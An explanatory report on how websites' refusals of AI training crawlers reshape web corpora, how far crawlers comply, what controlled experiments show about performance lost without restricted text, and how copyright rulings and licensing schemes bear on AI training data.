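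*Is Misinformation More Open?* reports a second test, in which the researchers requested each site's homepage under an ordinary name and then under ClaudeBot's name, changing nothing else. About a quarter of each group blocked the ClaudeBot request (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites). Only about 3% of misinformation sites refuse ClaudeBot in robots.txt, so their servers are much less open than those files suggest. In some cases, security software may block the request without the operator having made any decision about AI. When the researchers used an older Anthropic name, 18.0% of reputable sites blocked the request, compared with 10.2% of misinformation sites.

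### How much could the mixture change?

Suppose a corpus has 20 units of reputable news for each unit of misinformation. A developer collects a new version with a crawler that obeys blocking requests, and 50% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites block it. If every site supplies the same amount of text, 10 units of reputable news and 0.95 units of misinformation remain. The blocking alone lowers the ratio from 20 to 1 to about 10.5 to 1 and raises misinformation from 4.8% to 8.7% of the two combined.

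In general, if a share *a* of reputable text and a share *b* of misinformation disappear:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

The measured figures for GPTBot, 52.5% and 4.8%, give almost exactly 10 to 1. The 60.0% and 9.1% figures are the wrong ones to use here because they count sites that refuse at least one of 63 AI crawlers, and no developer runs all of them.

This calculation probably overstates the change, partly because sites that remain open reprint some of the refused text, such as agency stories that many papers carry. If half of the refused reputable text survives on open sites, 15 units are left and the ratio is 15.8 to 1.

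Quality filters also reduce the effect. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of reputable news and 30% of misinformation. The corpus then starts with 18 units of reputable news to 0.3 of misinformation, or 60 to 1, and refusals lower the ratio to about 32 to 1. The ratio still falls by nearly half, but misinformation rises only from 1.6% to 3.1% of the total. This benefit depends on the filter telling the two kinds of text apart, and a quality score like Olmo 3's doesn't measure accuracy.

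Some servers block ClaudeBot without disallowing it in robots.txt. This also narrows the gap, because it removes at least a quarter of the misinformation sites rather than 3%. A developer can also take more text from the reputable sites that remain open.

The illustration treats all sites as equal in size, but large sites refuse AI crawlers more often than small ones. If that is also true of reputable news sites, the 50% that refuse could hold considerably more than 50% of the text.

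Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a change in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl, divided by date. Outlets with high factual accuracy supplied 0.46% of the tokens in its 2020 release and 0.26% in its 2025 release. The drop is about as large as the calculation predicts, but comparing two dates can't establish the cause, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking was responsible. Common Crawl may have visited different pages, publishers may have added paywalls, or the rest of the web may have grown faster. These outlets supplied so little of FineWeb to begin with that the drop changed its overall makeup by only 0.2 percentage points.

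They found no general decline in quality by another measure. They scored samples from each FineWeb release with the program that FineWeb's makers use to pick out educational text. On average, 8.3% of tokens passed the threshold before 2022, and 9.7% have passed since. This is good evidence against the idea that refusals have removed most useful explanations from the web. It tells us little about news, because the program doesn't measure whether a report is accurate or recent. The test also covered only English.

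Whether a change in the mixture makes a model less accurate is a question for training experiments.

### Text collected before its owner refused

Restricted tokens may still be in the corpus. C4 comes from pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019, more than four years before OpenAI announced GPTBot, and it still contained all the text that Longpre and colleagues counted as restricted. Their figures show how much of an old corpus a compliant crawler could not collect again.

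Developers value FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with the highest educational scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that websites had blocked Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. The downloadable dataset still includes that text.

When a website refuses AI crawlers, developers lose its new text first, because archived crawls still contain the older text. Suppose a newspaper has published the same number of articles each year since 2014 and refused all AI crawlers at the end of 2023. A developer who assembles a corpus from archived crawls at the end of 2026 could still have articles from ten of its thirteen years. The corpus would have none of the newspaper's reporting from 2024 onwards, so it would become outdated long before it lost much text. A developer who relied only on a new crawler would have nothing from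 the newspaper, which favours companies that collected early.

Image datasets have a different timing problem, because many of them contain links rather than pictures. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links with captions from Common Crawl. Each developer who uses the list has to download the images again. They checked a sample of the English-language part, concentrating on the 50 sites that supplied the most images. Of the roughly 1.13 million links for which they had usable robots.txt rules, about 314,000 (28%) were from sites that now refuse Common Crawl's crawler completely.

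Common Crawl follows robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suggest that these sites changed their rules after it had visited. Another possible explanation is that images are often stored on a different site from the page that displays them. Common Crawl could have copied the page and its image link without checking the rules of the site that stores the image.

In either case, the refusal doesn't prevent a later download. By default, the usual download software doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, ClaudeBot or any other named crawler, so rules addressed to those names don't apply to it. In the sample, 93% of the links to sites that mention GPTBot led to sites that ban it entirely. Of the links to sites with rules for all visitors, only 3.9% led to sites whose rules closed the whole site. A developer can therefore train on an image without breaking any rule in the file, even if the host has refused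 every AI crawler it could name.

The list also makes provenance harder to trace because it records where each image is stored but not the page on which it appeared. More than a quarter of the images from the 50 largest sources are on delivery networks, which store files for many websites, and nobody can tell from a network's terms what a website's owner allows. Lee and colleagues recommend including the page's address in such datasets. Recording the collection date would also help establish whether an image was copied before or after the owner refused.

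### Do crawlers comply?

Refusals change a corpus only if crawlers comply. In the university test by Kim and colleagues, Amazon's crawler, GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed the complete ban. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, scored 0.20 out of 1, and Apple's main crawler scored 0.04 although Apple promises to follow robots.txt. A smaller test by Liu and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that six of the seven AI bots that visited complied, as their operators had promised. The exception was Bytespider, whose operator, ByteDance, had made no promise.

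Partial refusals worked less well, which matters for publishers who want to offer some pages and withhold others. When Kim and colleagues left one section of the site open and closed the rest, GPTBot scored only 0.31, while ClaudeBot still scored 1.

A bot may also fail to notice a new refusal. In the strictest part of the test, 15 of the 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On other sites that Kim and colleagues watched for 40 days, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. Google's guideline is once a day. Bots could therefore still be copying a publisher's articles a week after it refuses.

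These scores cover only bots that identify themselves. Deck notes that Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes a local news organisation in California that looked for a way to block bots itself after they ignored its refusals. Few sites block bots themselves. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test in which ten automated visitors tried 21,491 sites, and about 65% of the sites admitted all ten. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in showing that sites lack it, but the result fits the other evidence that most refusals are only requests. An exception is the magazine publisher People Inc., which began blocking bots by default at the server at the start of 2026. The number of different bots it blocks rose from 2,000 to more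 than 30,000.

Text can also reach a developer through a bot that the site didn't block, such as the one that loads pages for ChatGPT. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page's text could enter the training data that way, even if GPTBot obeyed the site's refusal.

Google's refusal option is harder to check than any of these. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Googlebot still collects the page for search, and Google then decides which uses to exclude. Website operators can see in their server logs whether GPTBot stays away, but the logs look the same whether or not Google keeps its promise.

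## Do models trained without restricted text know less or make more mistakes?

The data compliance gap is the difference in performance between models trained with and without text from sites that refuse crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* and made the most direct measurement of the gap by training models that differed only in their corpus and giving them the same tests. The gap depends on the test, the size of the model and the amount of training text. A model could lose nothing on school science, for example, but a good deal on medicine. The evidence differs for general ability, specialist knowledge, factual reliability and freshness, so it helps to consider them separately.

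### A controlled comparison

Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They removed every page from sites that, in January 2025, disallowed all crawlers or any crawler run by one of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. This removed 8% of the tokens. A single developer following only the rules that apply to its own crawler would usually lose less, because the study removed even sites that had refused only ByteDance's crawler.

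Removing text from sites that refuse crawlers hardly changed the mix of subjects in the corpus. The share of news and science pages fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose slightly. A lot of the removed text also survived as copies on other sites. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* page. Afterwards 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had reprinted or quoted the articles. Early in 2020, for instance, an Associated Press report on a new virus in Wuhan appeared both on a medical news site that now refuses crawlers and on a newspaper site that doesn't.

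They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 100 billion tokens from each version. To simulate every news publisher refusing, they trained a third model on text that also excluded the sites of 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. Across ten standard tests, the model trained with the restricted text averaged 42.5%, the one without it 42.8%, and the one that also lacked the news sites 42.6%.

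These averages suggest that the text made no difference, but several of the tests could hardly have detected one:

| Test | Score from guessing | With restricted text | Without it | Also without news sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
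| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |

On CommonsenseQA, all three models scored within a point of guessing, so the test can't show whether one of them had lost knowledge. The model trained without restricted text has a small lead only because of WinoGrande. Without that test, the averages are 41.4% for the model trained with restricted text and 41.1% for the model trained without it. The fairest tests are the ones on which the models did well. On four of these, including ARC-Easy and PIQA, the difference was less than a point in either direction. This is good evidence that refusals did little harm to a small model's basic abilities, but weak evidence about harder tasks.

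The baseline is a bigger problem because neither corpus contained pages from sites that had already refused Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt when it visits a site. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing text that an archive had collected before the refusal. It leaves out text that no crawler collected, such as articles behind paywalls, most published books and anything a site put online after it blocked Common Crawl.

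Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap might be wider in a larger model, because it memorises more of its training text. Their models were trained on only about a sixtieth as much text as the Olmo 3 mixture contains. But more text also contains more copies of each fact, which would narrow the gap. They found some sign of this when they trained a model for 1.7 trillion tokens and the gap on a set of factual tests shrank. It is therefore unclear which effect would be stronger in a large commercial model.

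### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A much stricter test is to leave out everything that lacks an open licence, whether or not its owner has refused. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes such a corpus, with eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books, program code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Its makers accept only licences that allow any use, so they leave out text released only for non-commercial use. To find usable web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons labels and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a label often covers one picture rather than the whole page.

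They first compared corpora by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. Their corpus beat three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test. FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary web text, did best on most tests, but the open corpus won on MMLU and ARC, which draw on academic and school subjects. It did significantly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which are about everyday situations. Performance on HellaSwag depends heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. Few people openly license this kind of writing, so a corpus built from permissions contains little of it. The people who write it are also the individual owners whom a developer can't afford to approach one by one.

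The team then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters. One saw 1 trillion tokens and the other 2 trillion. How good they look depends on the comparison:

| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1 7B, MPT-7B and others of the same size and training budget | Ahead on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on code |
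| Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2 7B, an early OLMo model and DeepSeek LLM | About level, with strong results on MMLU and code |
| Both | Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens | Behind on most tests |

The models in the first two rows date from 2023 and 2024. Matching them shows that openly licensed text is about as useful per token as the web text developers used then. Cleaning methods have improved since, so the result doesn't show that open text matches the best current corpora.

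The comparison with Qwen3 has more to do with quantity. The whole Common Pile is about 2 trillion tokens before cleaning, at roughly four bytes per token. The team had to repeat its smaller sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens of good text, and repeated some of them up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. Repetition brings diminishing returns, and training for 36 trillion tokens would have required repeating the smallest sources more than 200 times. Strict permission requirements therefore seem to limit the amount of text a developer can use more than its quality.

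In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It did best on standard language tests among the openly licensed models of its size that they compared, but worse than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models. They didn't try to build the best possible small model or train a matching one on ordinary web text, so the result is better evidence of the Common Pile's quality than of how much excluding restricted text weakens a model.

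### Apertus

Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is the largest test of training that respects websites' refusals. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team applied the refusals in sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 to pages crawled in earlier years, so a page from 2016 was dropped if its site had refused AI crawlers by 2025. Fan and colleagues used the same rule, and several researchers worked on both projects.

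When the Apertus models were released in September 2025, they were the strongest fully open models of their size on multilingual tests. Developers of fully open models publish the training data as well as the model. The Apertus models also beat some models whose developers publish only the model. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, which helps explain its lead.

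The results can't isolate the effect of refusals, because nobody trained a second Apertus that included the pages the team left out. The team also changed the training method to stop the models from reciting their training text, and it removed toxic passages and personal information. If Apertus is weaker than a rival on some test, any of these choices could be the reason, as could the rival's larger budget or better training after the main stage.

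Competing models have also improved. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that people had downloaded the models more than four million times by September 2026, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited their competitiveness. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the models, has since announced Apertus 1.5, with reasoning, image input and a longer context. These improvements come mostly from methods and money rather than from access to more web pages. Apertus shows that a developer can honour refusals and still build a useful large model, but it remains unknown how much better the model would have been with the excluded pages.

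### When a language has little other text

English has so much text that one source can often replace another. Norwegian has far less, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov et al., 2024) reports a much larger effect from leaving out restricted text. Norwegian publishers had asked the government for compensation if developers trained on their work, and the government told the National Library to find out what that work was worth to a model.

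The library had already digitised nearly every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. With the consent of rightsholders' organisations, the researchers built two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words of web text, public documents, code and works out of copyright. The extended corpus increased the total to 82 billion words. About 26 billion of the added words came from protected books and newspapers, and most of the others were in English and other Scandinavian languages, which the researchers included to keep the proportions between languages the same.

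The study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of tokens, or about three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one. It tested both models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as reading comprehension, translation and world knowledge. The model trained on the extended corpus, which included books and newspapers, ranked higher on all nine skills, and its average score was 6.73% higher.

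To see which texts mattered, they took the base model and trained it further on different parts of the protected collection:

| Protected text added | Words (billions) | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books only | 12.4 | +3.22% |
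| Fiction only | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain, although they had fewer words than the nonfiction books. In English, by contrast, Fan and colleagues removed more than a thousand news sites and saw almost no change. A likely reason is that other English pages repeat what the newspapers report, while in Norwegian the newspapers supply much of the good modern prose.

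The gains in the table are probably somewhat too high, because each of these models received about 16% more training than the base model and no control model received the same extra training on ordinary text. The comparison between kinds of text is fairer, because the models trained on each kind received the same amount of extra training. The result for fiction also depends on the tests, none of which measured creative writing or understanding of plot. The model trained on novels did produce more varied text.

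The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. The model further trained without protected text ranked higher on sentiment analysis and world knowledge, and the model further trained with it ranked higher on reading comprehension and translation. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the total amount of training may matter more than the source of the text, or that Mistral may already have been trained on similar protected material. They can't tell which explanation is right because Mistral's developer hasn't published its training data. If the second is right, a developer that avoids Norwegian newspapers could still be relying on unlicensed text that another developer used.

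For a small language, permission from publishers matters most to a developer who starts from scratch, and much less to one who adapts an English model. Owners of text in that language have more bargaining power than English publishers do, though not always much. After seeing the results, some Norwegian rightsholders asked to reinterpret their agreements, and the researchers withheld the models they had planned to release. The researchers trained replacements without the affected newspapers, which contained about a billion words, and the replacements performed about as well.

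### Books and long documents

Books3 was a large collection of copyrighted books that developers used until infringement complaints led to its removal from the internet. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without it, all of them versions of Llama 2 7B that various methods had adapted to read longer documents. The comparison uses perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

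| Test text, 32,000 tokens long | YaRN, with Books3 | YaRN, without | CEPE, with Books3 | CEPE, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2.34 | 2.57 | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Public-domain novels | 6.32 | 7.14 | 6.66 | 6.80 |
| Mathematical proofs | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.26 | 2.45 |

YaRN and CEPE are two of the methods for reading longer text. Without Books3, perplexity rose in every case, by 2% to 13%. Han and colleagues suggest that books by professional writers are well organised and contain less noise than other text. That could explain why the models also became worse at predicting scientific papers, which Books3 doesn't contain.

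Some of the CEPE gap may have another cause. Han and colleagues reran CEPE themselves without Books3, so the two sets of figures may come from different training runs. Their own method, trained only without Books3, recovered part of the loss. On the scientific papers it scored 2.46, compared with 2.51 for CEPE without the books and 2.34 for CEPE with them.

This result need not contradict the Norwegian finding that novels lower a model's scores, because the two experiments measured different things. The Norwegian tests covered skills such as answering questions and translating, while perplexity on long documents measures how well a model follows a long text. Books are one of the few sources of such texts. A developer could replace some copyrighted books with out-of-copyright ones, which are plentiful in the Common Pile, but a model trained on those would learn the style and assumptions of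 an earlier century.

### Specialist knowledge

Fan and colleagues found the clearest loss in medicine. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without restricted text and trained it on 100 billion more. These additional tokens included refused pages from one subject at a time, in the same proportion as in the full corpus.

| Refused text added in the last phase | PubMedQA | Health and science claims |
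|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

PubMedQA is a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. A model that always answered "yes" would get about 55%. The standard test set has 500 questions, so the gain of 1.6 points is eight more correct answers. A single gain this small could easily be chance, and adding the medical text slightly lowered the score in a shorter training run. The larger gain on the second test makes a real effect more believable.

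The medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science, and the experiment included each kind of text at its natural share. It therefore shows where a general corpus depends most on sites that refuse, but it can't show that medical text is worth more per page. A few sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the publisher BioMed Central, supplied most of the refused medical text, so a developer could negotiate with them one at a time.

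Part of the measured gap in specialist subjects is avoidable because some of this text is openly licensed and can be used without negotiation. BioMed Central publishes its articles under open licences, and the Common Pile includes openly licensed medical papers from the PubMed Central archive. The question site Stack Exchange is on Fan and colleagues' list of refusing sites, but its users' posts carry an open licence and the Common Pile includes them.

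The maths and science tests showed no consistent gap. Fan and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because their science test checks recall of textbook facts, while these subjects are difficult mostly because of the reasoning, which small models do badly. But they found that the model without restricted text was worse at questions based on tables, lists and databases. They think this is because scientific and medical pages contain many tables, but they didn't test this separately.

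### Facts and false claims

The evidence on whether models trained without restricted text know fewer facts comes mainly from the *New York Times*, which refuses AI crawlers. Fan and colleagues used the newspaper's articles to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details of particular events, with four options each. The model trained on restricted text got 28.9% right, the model trained without it got 27.5%, and the one trained without any of the listed news sites got 27.3%. Guessing would give 25%. The model trained on restricted text was also slightly more likely to continue an article in its original words.

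More training made a bigger difference than the newspaper's text did. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without the refused pages scored 30.2%, higher than the shorter run that included them. When the researchers added refused news at the end of the longer run, the model scored 30.1%.

Questions about well-known events should be the least affected, because many sites report them. If half of all news sites refused crawlers, each deciding independently, an event covered by ten sites would be missing from the corpus about once in a thousand cases (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). An event covered by three sites would be missing in one case in eight, and a story reported by only one local paper would be missing half the time. Standard tests mostly cover widely reported facts, so a model could lose most local reporting without any change in its average score.

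The evidence on false statements is more limited. The model trained without restricted text did noticeably worse on one set of questions that people had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles teach a model to resist false claims. If so, the loss of restricted text matters more than one would expect from its 8% share of tokens, because reputable news sites refuse crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. But the same model did no worse on a test of political claims, even after the researchers had removed all the listed news sites. Newspapers should help most on that test, so the explanation is doubtful.

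Small models trained on open text make many factual mistakes. He et al. asked several models to write short biographies of 183 people, used software to split each biography into single claims, and checked the claims against web search results. The search results supported only 9% of TinyComma's claims and 16% of the larger Comma model's. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the open corpus, since small models invent facts whatever their training data.

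The same work tested a way to keep a large model's knowledge while reducing its copying. At each step, software combines the next-token probabilities of a small model trained on open text with those of a large model trained on everything:

combined probability ∝ (small model's probability)^w × (large model's probability)^(1 − w)

The software sets *w*, between 0 and 1, so that the combined output stays within a fixed total distance of what the small model would have written. When the large model has memorised a passage from a novel, the two models' predictions differ sharply and the software gives more weight to the small one. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, the method removed at least three quarters of the measurable excess copying from 16 novels in copyright, and 53% of the claims in its biographies had support. Most of the additional facts must have come from Llama, which trained on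 restricted text. The method therefore protects authors from copying, but developers still need the restricted text. He et al. note that it may also suppress rare facts that nobody owns, because the small model hasn't learned those either.

### Recent events

Nobody has directly measured how refusals affect a model's knowledge of recent events. Fan and colleagues included two tests that come close, one using Reuters articles from 2021 onwards and the other using facts that Wikipedia's editors have changed over time. Adding refused news back to the longer run left the Reuters score about the same (65.1% without it, 64.6% with it) and raised the Wikipedia score from 52.8% to 54.1%. They treat the Reuters difference as noise. They don't count the Wikipedia gain as a consistent signal, because medical text had raised that score by as much in the shorter run.

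Their design could not have shown a serious loss of up-to-date knowledge, because both versions of the corpus lack anything a newspaper published after it blocked Common Crawl. To measure the effect, researchers would need to license recent articles from sites that block crawlers and include them in only one corpus. The Norwegian team had such access to newspapers but didn't publish separate results for recent events.

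Refusals may also spread to more sites. Fan and colleagues think that many small publishers currently make up for the large ones that have refused, and they leave open what would happen if the small ones refused too. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing platforms and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. If one of those platforms changed its default setting, thousands of small sites could close to crawlers in a week. The experiment without news sites is partly reassuring, but it removed only sites on a list of 1,158 publishers and left in reprints on other sites.

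### Looking up the missing text

A model doesn't need to have trained on an article if it can read the article when a user asks about it. Chatbots now routinely do this by searching the web. The only measurement here that bears on how well this replaces missing training text comes from Fan and colleagues' *New York Times* questions. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, answered 91.7% correctly from memory and 99.0% correctly when given the article.

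The check favours the model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions itself, so it may have found them unusually easy, and it was given the correct article, which a chatbot would have to find first. If search found the right article three times out of four and the model relied on memory the rest of the time, its score would be 0.75 × 99.0 + 0.25 × 91.7, or about 97.2%. The model also already knew most of the answers, so the test doesn't show how much search would help with a story missing from its training data. For a recent local event, search might take a model from guessing to answering almost every question correctly, or it might find nothing.

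Search is also limited by what a chatbot can access. Most site operators who refuse training crawlers still admit search crawlers, so a chatbot can look up much of the text missing from its training corpus when a user asks a question. It can't look up paywalled articles unless the developer has paid for them. Google's Gemini will be unable to train on or look up text from any site that uses the new shared training signal. If reputable sites also block search crawlers, more of what a chatbot finds when it checks a claim will come from the sites that stay open, which include most misinformation sites.

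Search also helps more with facts and recent events, where a single page contains the answer, than with abilities such as Norwegian grammar or following a long argument, which a model learns by training on a great deal of text. Medicine falls in between. PubMedQA normally supplies the summary of the relevant paper with each question, so if Fan and colleagues used the usual format, their model benefited from medical training text even when it was given the evidence. A model may need to train on many medical papers before it can use a new one well.

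## Can licensing bring scattered rights together?

A developer has little reason to buy a licence for text that it can lawfully copy without one. In the EU, whether such copying is lawful depends mostly on whether the owner has opted out of data mining. In the United States, it depends on fair use, which courts judge by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor favours a "transformative" use, meaning one that does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

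### What American courts have decided

The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court judgments. To write the questions, the contractor's writers drew on thousands of headnotes, which are short statements of legal points by Westlaw's editors. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that this use was not fair, because Ross aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

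Unlike a chatbot, which writes new text, Ross's software only returned passages that judges had written. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. The ruling binds trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. It also has little to do with fragmented rights, since one company owned all the headnotes and had refused to license its content to a rival.

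Two judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models in June 2025, two days apart. Ohio State University Libraries' *fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update* (2026) notes that purpose and market effect played a large role in both rulings. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning purchased print books were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can produce enough competing books to depress the market for the originals. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued hadn't offered useful evidence of that harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to poor lawyering.

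A case in New York could matter more than any of these. It combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. Publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The US government filed in support of fair use, as did Gans, who prefers a rule that lets developers train first and pay for harm later. Newspapers, record companies and screenwriters' unions support the plaintiffs. Stein had not ruled as of mid-November.

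In California, another judge is deciding whether Anthropic could lawfully train on song lyrics. She appeared open to the company's defence at a hearing in October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called its arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### What a win for developers would leave to license

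If the higher courts eventually agreed that training is fair use, developers would have a defence when owners sued them for copying, but owners would still have no duty to give them a copy. A publisher could keep its articles behind a paywall, and American law separately forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work. A developer that subscribed would usually have to accept the publisher's terms. If those terms forbade training, the publisher might sue for breach of contract even though the copying was fair use. Lawyers disagree about how far copyright law overrides such contracts. Using pirate libraries would also remain legally risky, since Alsup condemned Anthropic's pirated library in the same ruling that approved its training.

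Alsup's ruling gives developers a cheap way to avoid the problem of scattered rights in printed books. If a developer may buy a second-hand book for 20 dollars and scan it, the developer doesn't need to find the author or work out who holds the rights. Orphan works, which libraries spend hours per book trying to clear, become as easy to use as any others. The ruling also limits what publishers can charge for a licence, because developers wouldn't pay much more than the cost of buying and scanning the book unless the publisher added something such as clean files or a promise not to sue over the chatbot's answers.

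Developers can't buy second-hand copies of a newspaper's paywalled archive, so if they won in court, licences would mostly cover access to closed material, such as new reporting, scientific journals and the data feeds of large forums. Firms control most of this material, and there are few enough of them for developers to negotiate with each.

If the publishers win outright, a developer would need permission from every owner, so the number of owners would matter a great deal. The disputes could also end without a full win for either side, because courts disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm to the market. The Ohio State librarians note that the trial judge in the Ross case considered the effect on a potential market for training data. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees, since any owner could claim that it would have charged for the disputed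 use.

Stein has to follow American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), in which the appeals court for New York held that a company's photocopying of journal articles wasn't fair use, partly because the company could have bought a licence from a clearing house. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, cites Texaco in its brief to Stein and argues that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. On Texaco's reasoning, the duty to buy a licence depends partly on how easy it is to buy one. Developers might need permission for news and books but not for forum posts that nobody licenses, and each new collective licence would strengthen the case that they have to pay for the works it covers.

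### Ways of gathering permissions

| Arrangement | Whose works it covers | Who sets the price | What records result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | Works one publisher or platform controls | The two parties | A private contract and a delivery of files |
| Collective licence | Works of a society's members | The society, sometimes under a court's supervision | Lists of members, works and payments |
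| Extended collective licence | Members' works and similar works by non-members who don't opt out | The society and the user | The same lists, plus a list of opt-outs |
| Statutory licence | Every work of the kind the law names | A public body | Reports of use, if the law requires them |
| Trust modelled on bankruptcy law | Works of everyone with a claim, now or later | A payment schedule that a court approves | A register of claims |
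| Class settlement | Works of everyone in the class who doesn't opt out | Lawyers for the two sides, with a judge's approval | A list of works and claims |

In May 2024 OpenAI signed a licensing deal with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* said the deal could be worth more than 250 million dollars over five years. One contract could cover several newspapers' archives because News Corp already controlled most of the rights, which it had gathered for other reasons, largely through its journalists' employment contracts. OpenAI should know exactly which works it received, but outsiders can't see a list of them.

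A collective licence combines the rights of many owners. Composers have long joined societies that license all their members' songs to broadcasters for one fee. In 1979, the US Supreme Court ruled that such blanket licences were not automatically illegal price-fixing, because thousands of separate negotiations would have been impractical. In 2025, the Swedish music society STIM introduced a collective licence for AI training that requires licensees to use software that traces generated music back to the songs behind it. Selling rights jointly lowers the total price when a user needs every work, but can raise it when works can replace one another. Courts or regulators therefore often supervise these societies' rates.

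The Nordic countries have used extended collective licences since the 1960s to cover rights owners who never join a collecting society. A society that represents many authors of one kind of work agrees terms with a user, and the law then extends the agreement to similar works by non-members. Non-members can claim payment on the same terms or opt out. Norway's National Library has used such an agreement to put most Norwegian books of the twentieth century online for readers in Norway. Since 2019 EU law has expressly allowed member states to adopt the model, but owners must be able to opt out easily at any time, and the licence takes effect only in the country that grants it.

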